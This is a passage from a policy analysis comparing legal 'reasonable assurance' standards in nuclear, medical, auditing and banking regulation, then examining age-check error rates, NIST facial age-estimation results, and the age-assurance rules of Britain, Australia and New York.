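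The US Atomic Energy Act requires reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) licensing rules require it to find reasonable assurance that a plant can operate without endangering people. Because meltdowns cannot be studied in a controlled trial, the applicant submits a safety analysis that works through a set of assumed accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and shows that the plant would withstand them. NRC staff then check the analysis and assess whether the design meets the agency's technical rules.

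In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down an NRC rule on when the agency could order safety improvements at plants it had already licensed. The rule's wording allowed the NRC to consider cost even when deciding what adequate protection required. The court held that the NRC must ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, and may weigh cost only when it considers going further. An operator who cannot afford adequate protection therefore has to close the plant. But the court also wrote that adequate protection "need not, and almost certainly will not," mean zero risk.

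The court did not say how much risk is acceptable, and when the NRC rewrote its rule, the same court let the agency keep deciding case by case. In 2009 opponents of a new licence for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued over whether reasonable assurance meant 95% confidence. The NRC replied that reasonable assurance was based on sound technical judgement and compliance with the regulations, and did not correspond to 95% or any other percentage. This gives the agency flexibility to deal with unusual plants, but makes it hard for outsiders to show that the NRC has misjudged a risk.

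Auditors use "reasonable assurance" in a different sense. ISAE 3000 is an international standard for checking statements other than historical accounts, such as a company's description of how it protects personal data. The practitioner, usually an accountant, gives an opinion on whether the statement is right, and the relevant risk is approving a statement that is materially wrong. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances". In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still be meaningful to its readers.

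Readers can tell reasonable assurance from limited assurance by the wording of the conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that, in their opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, they state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that it is wrong. Someone who had checked very little could truthfully say the same, so the value of this conclusion depends on the work the practitioner did. Even reasonable assurance is not absolute, because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

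These meanings would call for very different evidence if a law required "reasonable assurance" about an age check that lets 12% of children through. Under the FDA's approach, the developer would test the check on a suitable sample of children and adults and argue that the benefits of the service outweigh the harm to the children who get in. Under the NRC's, the developer would analyse how the check could fail, and could not cite cost to justify inadequate protection. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the 12% figure is accurate without judging whether 12% is acceptable. The auditor's opinion would be the easiest to obtain but the least informative about whether children are safe, so a lawmaker who borrows the phrase should also specify what the assurance is about.

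### Reasonable belief in bank identity checks

Banks had to deal with unknowable facts about customers long before chatbot developers did. When someone opens an account, the bank cannot observe who that person really is, and forgers try to mislead it. Since 2003, US rules made under the USA PATRIOT Act have therefore required a bank to verify each customer's identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", with procedures that enable it to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

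For an ordinary customer, the bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. It can check these against documents, such as a driving licence or passport, or against other sources, such as a credit agency's records. It has to confirm only enough of these items to support its belief that it knows who the customer is. The agencies that wrote the rules explained that a bank may generally rely on a government-issued document without checking that it was properly issued, unless the document shows obvious signs of fraud.

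The regulator therefore examines the procedure. A bank may have complied even if it accepted an excellent forgery, and it has broken the rules if it checks nobody, even if all its customers are honest. This is fair to the bank, which controls its procedures but not the forgers. But compliance reveals very little about false acceptance, where an impostor gets an account. The rules set no maximum rate of false acceptance, and a bank can pass an inspection without anyone having estimated its rate.

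The rules are more useful on how to handle doubt. Each bank must have written procedures for cases where it cannot form a reasonable belief. These must cover when to refuse an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, when to close an account if they fail and when to report suspicious activity. The bank must also record how it verified each customer and keep the record for five years. An age-check rule could include both requirements, so that an uncertain result led to a restricted service or a second check instead of a guess.

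Checking a customer's identity at a bank is only partly comparable to checking a visitor's age on a website. A bank often discovers an impostor later, because money goes missing or a victim complains, but a website rarely finds out that it has let in a child. Most people also expect to show a passport to a bank, while many adults would object to showing one to a pornography site. "Reasonable" evidence of age may therefore have to be weaker than "reasonable" evidence of identity, even though the bank's file contains a date of birth.

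### The regimes compared

| Regime | Wording | Numerical target | Evidence accepted | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace safety | "So far as is reasonably practicable" | None in the Act; HSE's bands guide its own decisions | Good practice, then a comparison of risk with cost | The company, then HSE and the courts |
| US medical devices | "Reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness | None | Valid scientific evidence, mainly controlled investigations for effectiveness | The FDA |
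| US nuclear licensing | "Reasonable assurance"; "adequate protection" | None for adequate protection | Safety analysis and compliance with technical rules | The NRC |
| Auditing under ISAE 3000 | "Reasonable" or "limited" assurance | None | Enough checking to make a wrong approval acceptably unlikely | An independent practitioner |
| US bank identity checks | "Reasonable belief" | None | Documents, or comparison with independent records | The bank, then its supervisor |

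None of these legal tests sets a maximum failure rate. Aviation is an exception, with a published figure for critical failures. All five require the company to produce evidence first, but they differ in who judges it. An auditor whom the company hires and pays is in a weaker position than a regulator who can refuse a licence.

### Whether "reasonable" is too vague

Companies often complain that a word like "reasonable" is too vague to comply with. Under the American version of ALARP, US nuclear operators have for 50 years had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal dose limits. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey called this "a fair idea" but said that it forced companies into ever stricter protection and that people disagree about what is reasonable.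 In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement. The dose limits would stay, and a "graded approach" listing particular actions would replace the general duty, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* (McDermott, 2026).

The British Taskforce found a similar drift towards stricter protection. ONR started with HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million a year and divided it by the standard estimate that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of a fatal cancer. This gave a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR describes the target as a benchmark below which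 its inspectors need not look further, but the Taskforce says companies and regulators treat it as something to achieve. In 2006 ONR lowered the dose targets in its guidance because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had changed little.

The comparison with natural radiation is weaker than it looks, because the average dose is not harmless. On the same assumption, 2.7 millisieverts carries a 1 in 7,400 chance of a fatal cancer, and a company has no right to add to that risk just because nature adds more. The Taskforce's argument about cost is better. The designers of one proposed reactor added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 millisievert, the filters reduced the risk to the most exposed person by about 1 in 200 million a year. Even a rule that requires safety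 measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit would probably not require these filters.

But the filters are poor evidence against the word "reasonable", because a correct application of the British test would probably have excluded them. According to the Taskforce, companies take the extra precaution because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more. One company rejected a cheaper method of construction because it assumed that the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked about the method. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million. A vague standard does favour companies with the expertise and confidence to argue, and this drawback is probably greater for a start-up than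 for a nuclear weapons contractor.

Courts enforce the duty. HSE's prosecutions led to more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison. The word "reasonably" is less vague in an established trade than it looks, because a builder, for example, can find out what HSE accepts as good practice for scaffolding.

The main argument for using a word such as "reasonable" instead of a number is that what it requires can change without a new law. In the knitting-factory case, a 1972 government code treated 90 decibels as the level at which employers should act, and the UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could rely on that figure until the late 1980s. By then employers had reason to know that lower levels also damaged hearing, so the same statutory words required more of them. The standard can also fall. Under HSE's guidance, inspectors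 should accept weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. The Delaney Clause did not allow EPA to relax its standard in this way.

Under HSE's guidance, the standard also does not have to rise whenever someone does better. A precaution does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it, and a new technology is compulsory only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Those limits are sensible, but ONR's dose targets show that regulators can overlook them. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes one attempt to correct this, in which ONR published revised guidance to help companies write clearer and more proportionate safety arguments. ONR has also published a policy explaining that good practice informs its inspectors' judgement but that the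 law does not prescribe it.

The objection is strongest where the technology is new. A chatbot developer legally required to take "reasonable steps" to keep children out has no equivalent of the scaffolding standard to copy, and inspectors have few earlier cases for comparison. The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of checks it has accepted and rejected, with their measured error rates, and by revising the list as the technology improves. A developer could then plan for a definite target this year, knowing it may be stricter in three years.

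## How an age check makes errors

No age check has a single error rate, which complicates a public list of accepted and rejected checks. The rate depends on the ages of the people who take the check, the camera, the cut-off the company chooses and how hard children try to get past the check. A check can let a child in as an adult (false acceptance) or stop an adult as a child (false rejection). With a given technology, a company can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

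### Verification, estimation and inference

In 2025 an independent trial for the Australian government assessed more than 60 age-assurance technologies from 48 vendors. *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings* sorts them into verification, estimation and inference.

Verification starts from a recorded date of birth. The user might photograph a passport and take a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Or a bank, mobile network or credit card company confirms that its customer is an adult. The answer is exact if the record belongs to the user, but a child can borrow an older brother's passport or a parent's card. Verification also fails adults who have no documents. Rescorla and Cooper (2025), commenting on New York's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, cite a survey-based estimate that 15% of Americans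 aged 18 or 19, and 4% of those aged 20 to 24, had no valid government photo ID in 2020.

Age estimation usually uses a person's face, but sometimes their voice or hand movements. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps: software finds the face in the image, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, estimates their age and compares it with a cut-off. A model trained on photographs of people of known age makes the estimate, so it will be wrong for anyone who looks unusually old or young for their age. The liveness test is meant to stop a child from holding up a photograph of an adult, but Ofcom found that some British services had left it out.

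Age inference relies on information that already exists about the user. Examples include OpenAI's behaviour-based age prediction and services that look up an email address in commercial or government records. The result is a probability or a category such as "likely adult". It is unreliable when there is little information about the user, as with a new account, or when several people share an account. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025), inference is most accurate when it uses well-labelled behavioural signals.

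Inference can also fail people who are far from the age limit. Rescorla and Cooper cite figures from the vendor Verifymy, whose email check failed to confirm 11% of men aged 18 to 24 but 25% of men aged 25 to 29. A face check would normally do better with the older group, but an email check depends on the history of the address, and a 29-year-old may have a new one.

Face estimation was the most common method among the 32 services that Ofcom examined for its 2026 report, followed by matching a photo ID to a face. The average service offered three methods.

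### What a document check proves

A website generally cannot look up a visitor's true age. Many visitors have no account, and those who do may have typed in a false date of birth. Even a passport check establishes the user's age only if four things are true:

- the passport office recorded the right date of birth;
- the document is genuine;
- the selfie shows the person in the passport photograph;
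- the person who took the selfie is the one who goes on to use the account.

The software tests the second and third. It cannot test the last, so a 19-year-old can pass the check and hand the phone to a younger sister. A check on a credit card or phone contract may not involve a face, and then it proves only that the user has access to an adult's card or phone.

Companies also tend to keep the result. On the services Ofcom examined, completed checks peaked in August 2025 and then fell, probably because many services had linked each result to an account or device instead of checking the same people again. This is convenient for adults, but if a parent once passed the check on a family tablet, children who use that tablet may get access too.

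### Choosing a cut-off

The trade-off between the two errors is easiest to see in face estimation, where the company picks a number. The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Assume that the software's estimates are normally distributed around a person's true age with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, so that about two-thirds of estimates are within 2.5 years of the truth. If a is the true age and T is the cut-off, the chance that the estimate reaches the cut-off is

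1 − Φ((T − a) / 2.5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For someone who has just turned 17 and a cut-off of 18, z is 0.4 and the chance of passing is 34%.

A company can reduce this by setting a challenge age, a cut-off above the legal age. Anyone whose estimate falls below it has to pass a second check, such as showing a document. With a challenge age of 25, z rises to 3.2 and only about 0.07% of those 17-year-olds pass on the facial estimate alone. But about 88% of people who have just turned 22 also need a second check.

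| True age | Pass with cut-off 18 | Pass with cut-off 21 | Pass with cut-off 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5% | 0.3% | Less than 0.001% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% | 0.07% |
| 18 | 50% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 22 | 95% | 66% | 12% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 98% |

The inconvenience falls almost entirely on young adults. With a challenge age of 25, nearly every 18-year-old needs a second check, but only 2% of 30-year-olds do.

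A high challenge age also makes the error rate very sensitive to the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were 3.5 years instead of 2.5, the share of 17-year-olds who pass with a cut-off of 18 would rise only from 34% to 39%. With a challenge age of 25, it would rise sixteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.1%. A regulator therefore cannot work out the error rate of a challenge age from the software's typical error and needs someone to measure it directly.

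### What NIST measured

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the main public test. Developers submit their software, and NIST applies it to about 11 million official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes four sources: visa applications in Mexico, arrests, interviews at immigration offices, and border crossings. The ground truth is the recorded date of birth, or only the year of birth for arrest photographs. By August 2025 the report covered 33 algorithms from 20 developers.

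The table gives results for four of them on the photographs from immigration offices. The false acceptance rates are averages over both sexes and six regions of birth, and the last column gives all ages from 18 to 71 equal weight.

| Algorithm | 14-year-olds accepted, challenge age 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, challenge age 25 | 17-year-olds accepted, challenge age 28 | Adults sent to a second check, challenge age 25 |
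|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (June 2025) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Regula (July 2025) | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Yoti (July 2025) | 1.0% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Viante (November 2024) | 9.1% | 37.3% | 9.5% | 3.6% |

Among the 33 algorithms, the rate for 17-year-olds ranged from 1.9% (Idemia) to 52%. Even 1.9% is much worse than the illustration's rate of about 0.14%, averaged over everyone aged 17. This is partly because the illustration's spread of 2.5 years is optimistic. It implies an average error of 2.0 years, whereas Regula's algorithm, the most accurate on these photographs for people aged 18 to 24, had an average error of 2.2. But a normal curve with an average error of 2.2 years would still let through only about 0.3% of 17-year-olds, and Regula's algorithm let through 2.4%. Real estimates seem to include more large overestimates than a normal curve predicts. Hanaoka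 and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for this job because it does not count large overestimates.

The figures in the last column partly reflect the choice of challenge age. The ages 18 to 24 make up 7 of the 54 years from 18 to 71, so perfect software with a challenge age of 25 would still send 13% of adults to a second check. Better software would therefore do little to reduce second checks unless the company also lowered the challenge age. Viante's algorithm challenged only 3.6% of adults because it often overestimated ages, which is also why it let in so many children.

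Photographs from immigration offices are better than many selfies because they have even lighting, a plain background and no glasses. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Yoti's algorithm was 3.3 years on these photographs and 4.3 years on border photographs, which officers take in a hurry with a webcam. Estimates also vary when the person barely changes. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who has photographed himself in the same pose every day since 2000. The estimates changed by one to three years on average from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm.

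Developers could also submit a function that only reports whether someone is above an age limit. This function did no better than estimating the person's age and comparing it with the limit.

Age estimation is becoming more accurate. On the same set of visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in the 2024 report. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 a new algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate, 1.7% (plus or minus 1 percentage point), with a challenge age of 25. The article does not give the ages behind that figure, so it is unclear whether Dermalog's algorithm is better than Idemia's was with 17-year-olds. NIST updated its results again in July. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that there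 is still no best algorithm overall, because the rankings depend on the ages, demographic groups, image resolution and cut-off.

### Differences between demographic groups

Averages over several groups can conceal large differences between them. With a challenge age of 25, Yoti's July 2025 algorithm accepted these shares of 17-year-olds:

| Region of birth | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% |
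| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% |

The rates for girls are uncertain by two or three percentage points, but the gap between girls and boys is much larger. An algorithm from Innovatrics accepted 17% of the girls born in East Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. Most, but not all, algorithms did worse with girls. An early algorithm from Neurotechnology accepted 84% of boys born in West Africa and 6% of boys born in Eastern Europe.

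Bias in an age check can wrongly turn people away, and it also leaves some children with less protection because the check mistakes them for adults more often. The NYC Health Department has pointed out that a method can meet an overall error limit while far exceeding it for one sex or ethnic group. For Yoti, a test with equal numbers of East Asian girls and boys would give an overall error rate of 7%, although the rate for girls is 12%.

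NIST uses region of birth as a crude stand-in for ethnicity, and the data do not explain why the differences arise. According to Biometric Update, the differences were narrowing among the newest algorithms in May 2026. For example, Innovatrics had reduced its average error for people born in East Africa to below 3.5 years. That is progress, but a lower average error does not rule out a high false acceptance rate for East African girls.

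### The Australian trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) concludes that age checks can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively", and that no single solution suits every context. Error rates can still be very high close to the age limit. In the trial results cited by Rescorla and Cooper, Yoti's face check wrongly rejected 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds, 32% of 20-year-olds and 11% of 21-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over. The cut-off was evidently well below 25, because a challenge age of 25 would have stopped many 22-year-olds.

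A government that mainly wants to keep children out could reasonably call this effective, since rejected adults can try another method, although that may be harder for an 18-year-old without a passport. The word "effectively" does not specify how many children or young adults a check may misclassify, and that number will differ for each product in the trial.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

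A regulator needs an age check's rate of false acceptance among children and its rate of false rejection among adults, because overall accuracy can be good even when one of these rates is terrible. For example, if 5% of visitors are children, a check that lets everyone in is 95% accurate. NIST (2026) reports both rates for each algorithm, at particular ages and cut-offs, along with the average error, the share of estimates within a given number of years and the share of images the software could not process.

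The rate of false acceptance also depends on the ages of the children tested. Yoti's algorithm accepted 1.0% of 14-year-olds and 6.7% of 17-year-olds, so a developer could cut the measured rate almost sevenfold by testing 14-year-olds instead of 17-year-olds. A fair average would weight each age by how many children of that age try to get in. As an illustration, Hanaoka and colleagues assume that 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get past a check but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds. They admit these numbers are imprecise and recommend that analysts replace them with local ones.

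A "success rate" may not measure how often an age check is correct. Rescorla and Cooper explain that a vendor can count an attempt as a success whenever the photograph is good enough to produce an estimate, even if the software then mistakes an adult for a child. Ofcom found that, on average, 57.8% of the people who completed a check on the services it examined came out as over 18 or above the challenge age, but it cannot tell how much of that result reflects the quality of the checks and how much reflects who took them. The figure would be the same if every check was right and the other 42.2% were all children, or if no children took the check and it failed 42.2% of adults.

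Finally, most accuracy figures leave out circumvention. NIST does not test disguises, make-up or fake images, and it does not let people try again with a better photograph. A second attempt could matter a good deal, because the estimates of Kalina's age changed so much from day to day. If each attempt were independent, a 17-year-old with a 6.7% chance of passing would have a 29% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who looks young in one photograph usually looks young in the next. But a company that allows unlimited attempts cannot quote the single-attempt rate as its false acceptance rate.

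Some children will avoid the check, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in a place where the law does not apply. Rescorla and Cooper argue that a circumvention rate means little without a standard set of techniques to test, since some techniques work far better than others. Ofcom found that circumvention appeared to be low in Britain, but warned that children may not report all of it. Children may also have little need to get around checks, because almost half of the pornography services they visited had none.

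### How chained checks combine their errors

Most services let a person who fails one check try another. This helps adults but also gives children more chances. Suppose a face check wrongly accepts a share p of children, a document check wrongly accepts a share q, and every child who fails the face check tries the document check. If the two errors are independent, the total rate of false acceptance is

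1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

With Yoti's 6.7% for the face check and an invented 5% for borrowed documents, the two options together accept 11.4% of children. A third option that also accepts 5% raises the total to 15.8%. These totals assume that the errors are independent, but they may not be, because a child who looks older may also find it easier to pass with a sibling's passport. Whether or not they are independent, two options together accept at least as many children as the weaker one alone and at most the sum of the two rates, which here means between 6.7% and 11.7%.

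False rejection, by contrast, falls as checks are added, because an adult is shut out only after failing every one. In the earlier illustration, 88% of 22-year-olds are estimated to be under the challenge age of 25. If 4% of them have no ID and everyone else passes the document check, the service wrongly rejects about 3.5% of 22-year-olds. Adding an email check that fails to confirm 15% of those rejected would reduce this to about 0.5%. The true figure is probably higher, since young people without ID may also be missing from the records that an email check relies on. Rejection is more likely for 18-year-olds. Almost all of them need the second check, so if 15% have no ID, about 15% are shut out unless there is a third method.

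A company could instead require everyone to pass both checks. If the errors are independent, only 0.3% of the 17-year-olds would get in. But 88% of 22-year-olds could never enter. Requiring several tests makes more sense within a single method, such as a passport check that requires both a genuine document and a matching face.

Rescorla and Cooper propose that regulators limit the share of adults who cannot prove their age by any method offered. Few companies seem ready to report that share. Many of the services Ofcom examined had no appeal process, and only six gave it data on how many appeals had succeeded. False acceptance also needs a limit for all the checks combined, because three checks that each meet a 5% limit could together let in up to 15% of children. To measure the actual total, a tester would have to send the same group of children through every option the service offers and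 allow them as many attempts as a real user gets.

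## How accurate regulators require age checks to be

New York has capped the share of children at each age whom an age check may wrongly accept as adults. Britain, Australia and the European Union describe how good a check must be, or how hard a company must try, without giving a figure, so the company has to work out which error rates will satisfy the regulator. A platform using the same age check in all four places could need different evidence to defend it in each.

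### Britain's four criteria

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) divides Britain's "highly effective" standard for pornography sites into four criteria:

- technical accuracy, which is how well the method determines age in a laboratory test;
- robustness, which is how well it does so in actual use, including against tricks that children can easily find and might reasonably try;
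- reliability, which means that results are reproducible and come from trustworthy evidence, so a company that uses AI has to keep monitoring it after launch;
- fairness, which means avoiding bias, so a company has to compare error rates between groups of people.

Ofcom suggests ways to measure accuracy but sets no minimum. For a method that sorts users into adults and children, a company could measure how many children the method wrongly accepts as adults and how many adults it wrongly rejects. For a method that estimates an age in years, Ofcom's examples include the standard deviation, although NIST's tests showed that typical error is a poor guide to how many children get through.

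The closest thing to a minimum accuracy is an example of a breach, in which a company's check "routinely fails" to determine who is a child, and the company has either never evaluated its method or knows that the results are probably poor. A company and Ofcom could reasonably disagree about whether a check that lets through 12% of minors "routinely fails".

Ofcom also lists seven methods that can be highly effective: photo ID matching, facial age estimation, bank records, credit cards, mobile-network records, email histories and digital identity services. Using one of them does not guarantee compliance, because a company may set it up badly. A certificate from an outside scheme helps but does not guarantee compliance either, and a company is allowed to do its own testing. Ofcom judges the whole process a user goes through, so a good face check with a poor fallback could fail.

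Face estimation should come with a challenge age. In Ofcom's example, if tests show a "significant risk" of misjudging a 17-year-old by seven years, the software might estimate that child's age as 24, so the challenge age could be 25. But companies have to judge for themselves what counts as significant, and one that sets the threshold at 1 in 1,000 will need a higher challenge age than one that sets it at 1 in 20.

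The same duty covers some AI products. A company that offers a tool for generating pornographic images counts as the publisher of those images, even though a user wrote the prompt. If the tool is meant for other purposes, the company can avoid the duty by preventing it from producing pornography. Ofcom suggests blocking certain prompts, filtering the output, removing pornography from the training data and attacking these safeguards to find their weaknesses. The duty does not cover text on its own, so it would not apply to a chatbot that only writes erotic stories.

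### The first 69 million checks

In July 2026, Ofcom published its first assessment of how the checks were working. Across the 32 services it examined, users completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. Ofcom warns that the sample of 19 pornography, nine social media and four dating services is not representative. All of Britain's ten most popular pornography sites now have age checks, as do most of the top 100.

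Those numbers show that companies have installed checks as instructed, but they don't measure how often the checks are right. Ofcom wrote that the report was not meant to reach a definitive conclusion on effectiveness. Most of the services had considered accuracy when they chose a method, and many relied on third-party tests or certification. Even a modest error rate would matter at this scale. If children had taken one in ten of the 69 million checks and passed 5% of those, there would have been 345,000 false acceptances in six months.

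Ofcom was most critical of social media services that ask users for their age and then use behavioural inference to find the ones who lied. Inference is not among the seven listed methods, and its performance varied between services. Ofcom told companies to replace it or add a listed method unless they have "reliable evidence" that their own version is highly effective. Companies therefore bear the burden of proof, but one whose model misses 8% of children cannot tell in advance whether its evidence will be good enough.

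Some services that used face estimation had no challenge age, a serious omission because a cut-off of 18 lets through many 17-year-olds. Ofcom raised such problems privately with each service and withheld the services' names for confidentiality, so other companies cannot learn from the report which systems Ofcom considered good enough.

### Checking for 16 instead of 18

In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media platforms, starting in spring 2027. It asked Ofcom what a highly effective check would look like at that age, and Ofcom answered in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026), Ofcom found four methods "currently capable of being highly effective": photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank records and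 facial age estimation.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK social media ban* that Ofcom left out the other three methods on the adult list because they can only show that someone is 18 or over. A credit card check would keep out 15-year-olds, but no 16-year-old could pass it. Ofcom therefore shortened the list to avoid wrongly rejecting people who are old enough, rather than to avoid wrongly accepting people who are too young. Jackson notes that platforms could still offer the three methods to adults.

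Face estimation has a margin of error of a few years, so Ofcom suggests a second method to support it. Assuming the same 2.5-year spread as in the earlier illustration, a challenge age of 20 would let only 2% of people who had just turned 15 pass on their face alone, but about 95% of those who had just turned 16 would need the second method. Stanciuc reports that all four methods require photo ID in some form, and that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have it. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that more than 100,000 people aged 16 and 17 could lose access at first.

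Many adults will also have to have their age checked, but platforms can use what they already know about a user. The UK Government's *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online* gives the example of an account open for more than 16 years. Nobody under 16 today can have opened it, although a parent could have passed it on to a child.

Ofcom acknowledges that "no age assurance method is completely robust against circumvention by children", and will publish a report on circumvention within a year of the ban taking effect. In the meantime, platforms must take practical measures against it. Ofcom had already argued for several layers of protection in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026). It considered inference unsuitable for enforcing a ban, because a model that infers age from behaviour can identify a child only after the child has used the service. Ofcom does see a role for inference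 in finding under-16s who got past the first check, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026).

### Australia's "reasonable steps"

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent children from having accounts. This is a duty of effort, much like the British duty to reduce workplace risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Compliance depends on whether a platform did what was reasonable, not on how many children it missed. A platform that skipped an easy precaution could be in breach even if it missed fewer children than one that complied.

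The regulator, eSafety, does not expect platforms to verify every user, and its September 2025 guidance contains no legal accuracy figure. It recommends layers of checks. A platform might infer which accounts probably belong to children, ask those users for a selfie, and let anyone it has misjudged prove their age in another way. Relying only on the age that users type in is not a reasonable step, and a platform may not make government ID the only option.

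Layering spares most adults from a check, but the first layer limits how well the whole system can perform. Let s be the share of under-16s' accounts that the inference model flags, and p the share of flagged children who then pass the selfie check as over 16. The share of under-16s who keep their accounts is

(1 − s) + s × p.

As an example with invented figures, if an inference model flags 70% of the underage children who hold accounts and the selfie check wrongly passes 10% of those flagged, 37% of the children keep their accounts. A perfect selfie check would reduce that only to 30%, because the children the model misses never take it. If the model instead flagged 90%, with the original selfie check, the figure would fall to 19%. A regulator that tested only the selfie software would miss the larger source of error.

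In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include multiple accounts held by the same children, and probably unused accounts. The figure is evidence that the platforms took substantial action, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it excludes the accounts they missed and does not separate out those that belonged to people over 16.

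Six months into Australia's ban, Ofcom told the UK government that services were using age inference to meet their Australian duties, but that the evidence did not yet show it was good enough for a ban on under-16s (Griffiths, 2026, *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*). British ministers present "highly effective" as a tougher standard than Australia's "reasonable steps". This is plausible, since a company can take reasonable steps that don't work very well, but neither country has published the error rates that would prove it.

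### New York's limits by age

New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars platforms from showing addictive feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent. This is the state's term for feeds of other users' posts that a platform personalises using information about the viewer. The Act required the state's attorney general to identify "commercially reasonable and technically feasible" ways of determining that a user is not a minor. Her final rules, issued on 28 July 2026 and in force from 25 January 2027, set numerical criteria for those methods.

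The rates in the table come from Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. The last column applies them to 100,000 children of a single age who all complete a check and get a definite result.

| Age | Maximum rate of false acceptance | Children who may pass as adults, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each age from 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Each age from 8 to 13 | 1% | 1,000 |
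| 14 and 15 | 2% | 2,000 |
| 16 | 8% | 8,000 |
| 17 | 15% | 15,000 |

If 100,000 children of each age from 0 to 17 took a check that only just met the limits, 33,800 of the 1.8 million (1.9%) would pass. About two-thirds of those would be 16 or 17. The limits are loosest at the ages where a check is most likely to be wrong and where a mistake probably does the least harm. Separate limits for different ages prevent a developer from improving its score by testing 14-year-olds instead of 17-year-olds.

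Some facial age-estimation software can meet these limits. In NIST's tests with a challenge age of 25, Yoti's algorithm was well within them for both 14- and 17-year-olds, while Viante's far exceeded them at both ages. Results may be worse with users' selfies than with NIST's official photographs.

The limits also help in judging a single average, such as the 12% of minors whom OpenAI's software reportedly classed as adults. New York's rules cover social media feeds, not chatbots. If they did apply to chatbots, a system that met every limit could misclassify 12% of minors overall only if at least 57% of the minors tested were 17, because the limit for every younger age is 8% or less. With equal numbers of children at each age from 13 to 17, it could misclassify at most 5.6%.

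### Inconclusive results

The limits do not count users who fail or refuse to provide data, or checks that end without a definite result. A second provision makes this exclusion more important. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor.

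This exception protects adults whom the software cannot assess, but it could let in far more children than the table shows. Suppose 100,000 12-year-olds take the checks and every method is inconclusive for 10% of them. The platform may treat those 10,000 as adults, and may wrongly accept 1% of the other 90,000. The total is 10,900, nearly 11 times the figure in the table. For 17-year-olds, the total would be 23,500, about 1.6 times the table's figure. The exception therefore weakens the rules most for younger children, for whom the limits are strictest.

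The definition of "inconclusive" therefore matters a lot, and KGI (2025) complained in its comments on the draft rules that they did not define the term clearly. Testers must at least measure how often each method gives an inconclusive result, so the attorney general will be able to see whether a platform relies heavily on the presumption.

### Circumvention and certification in New York

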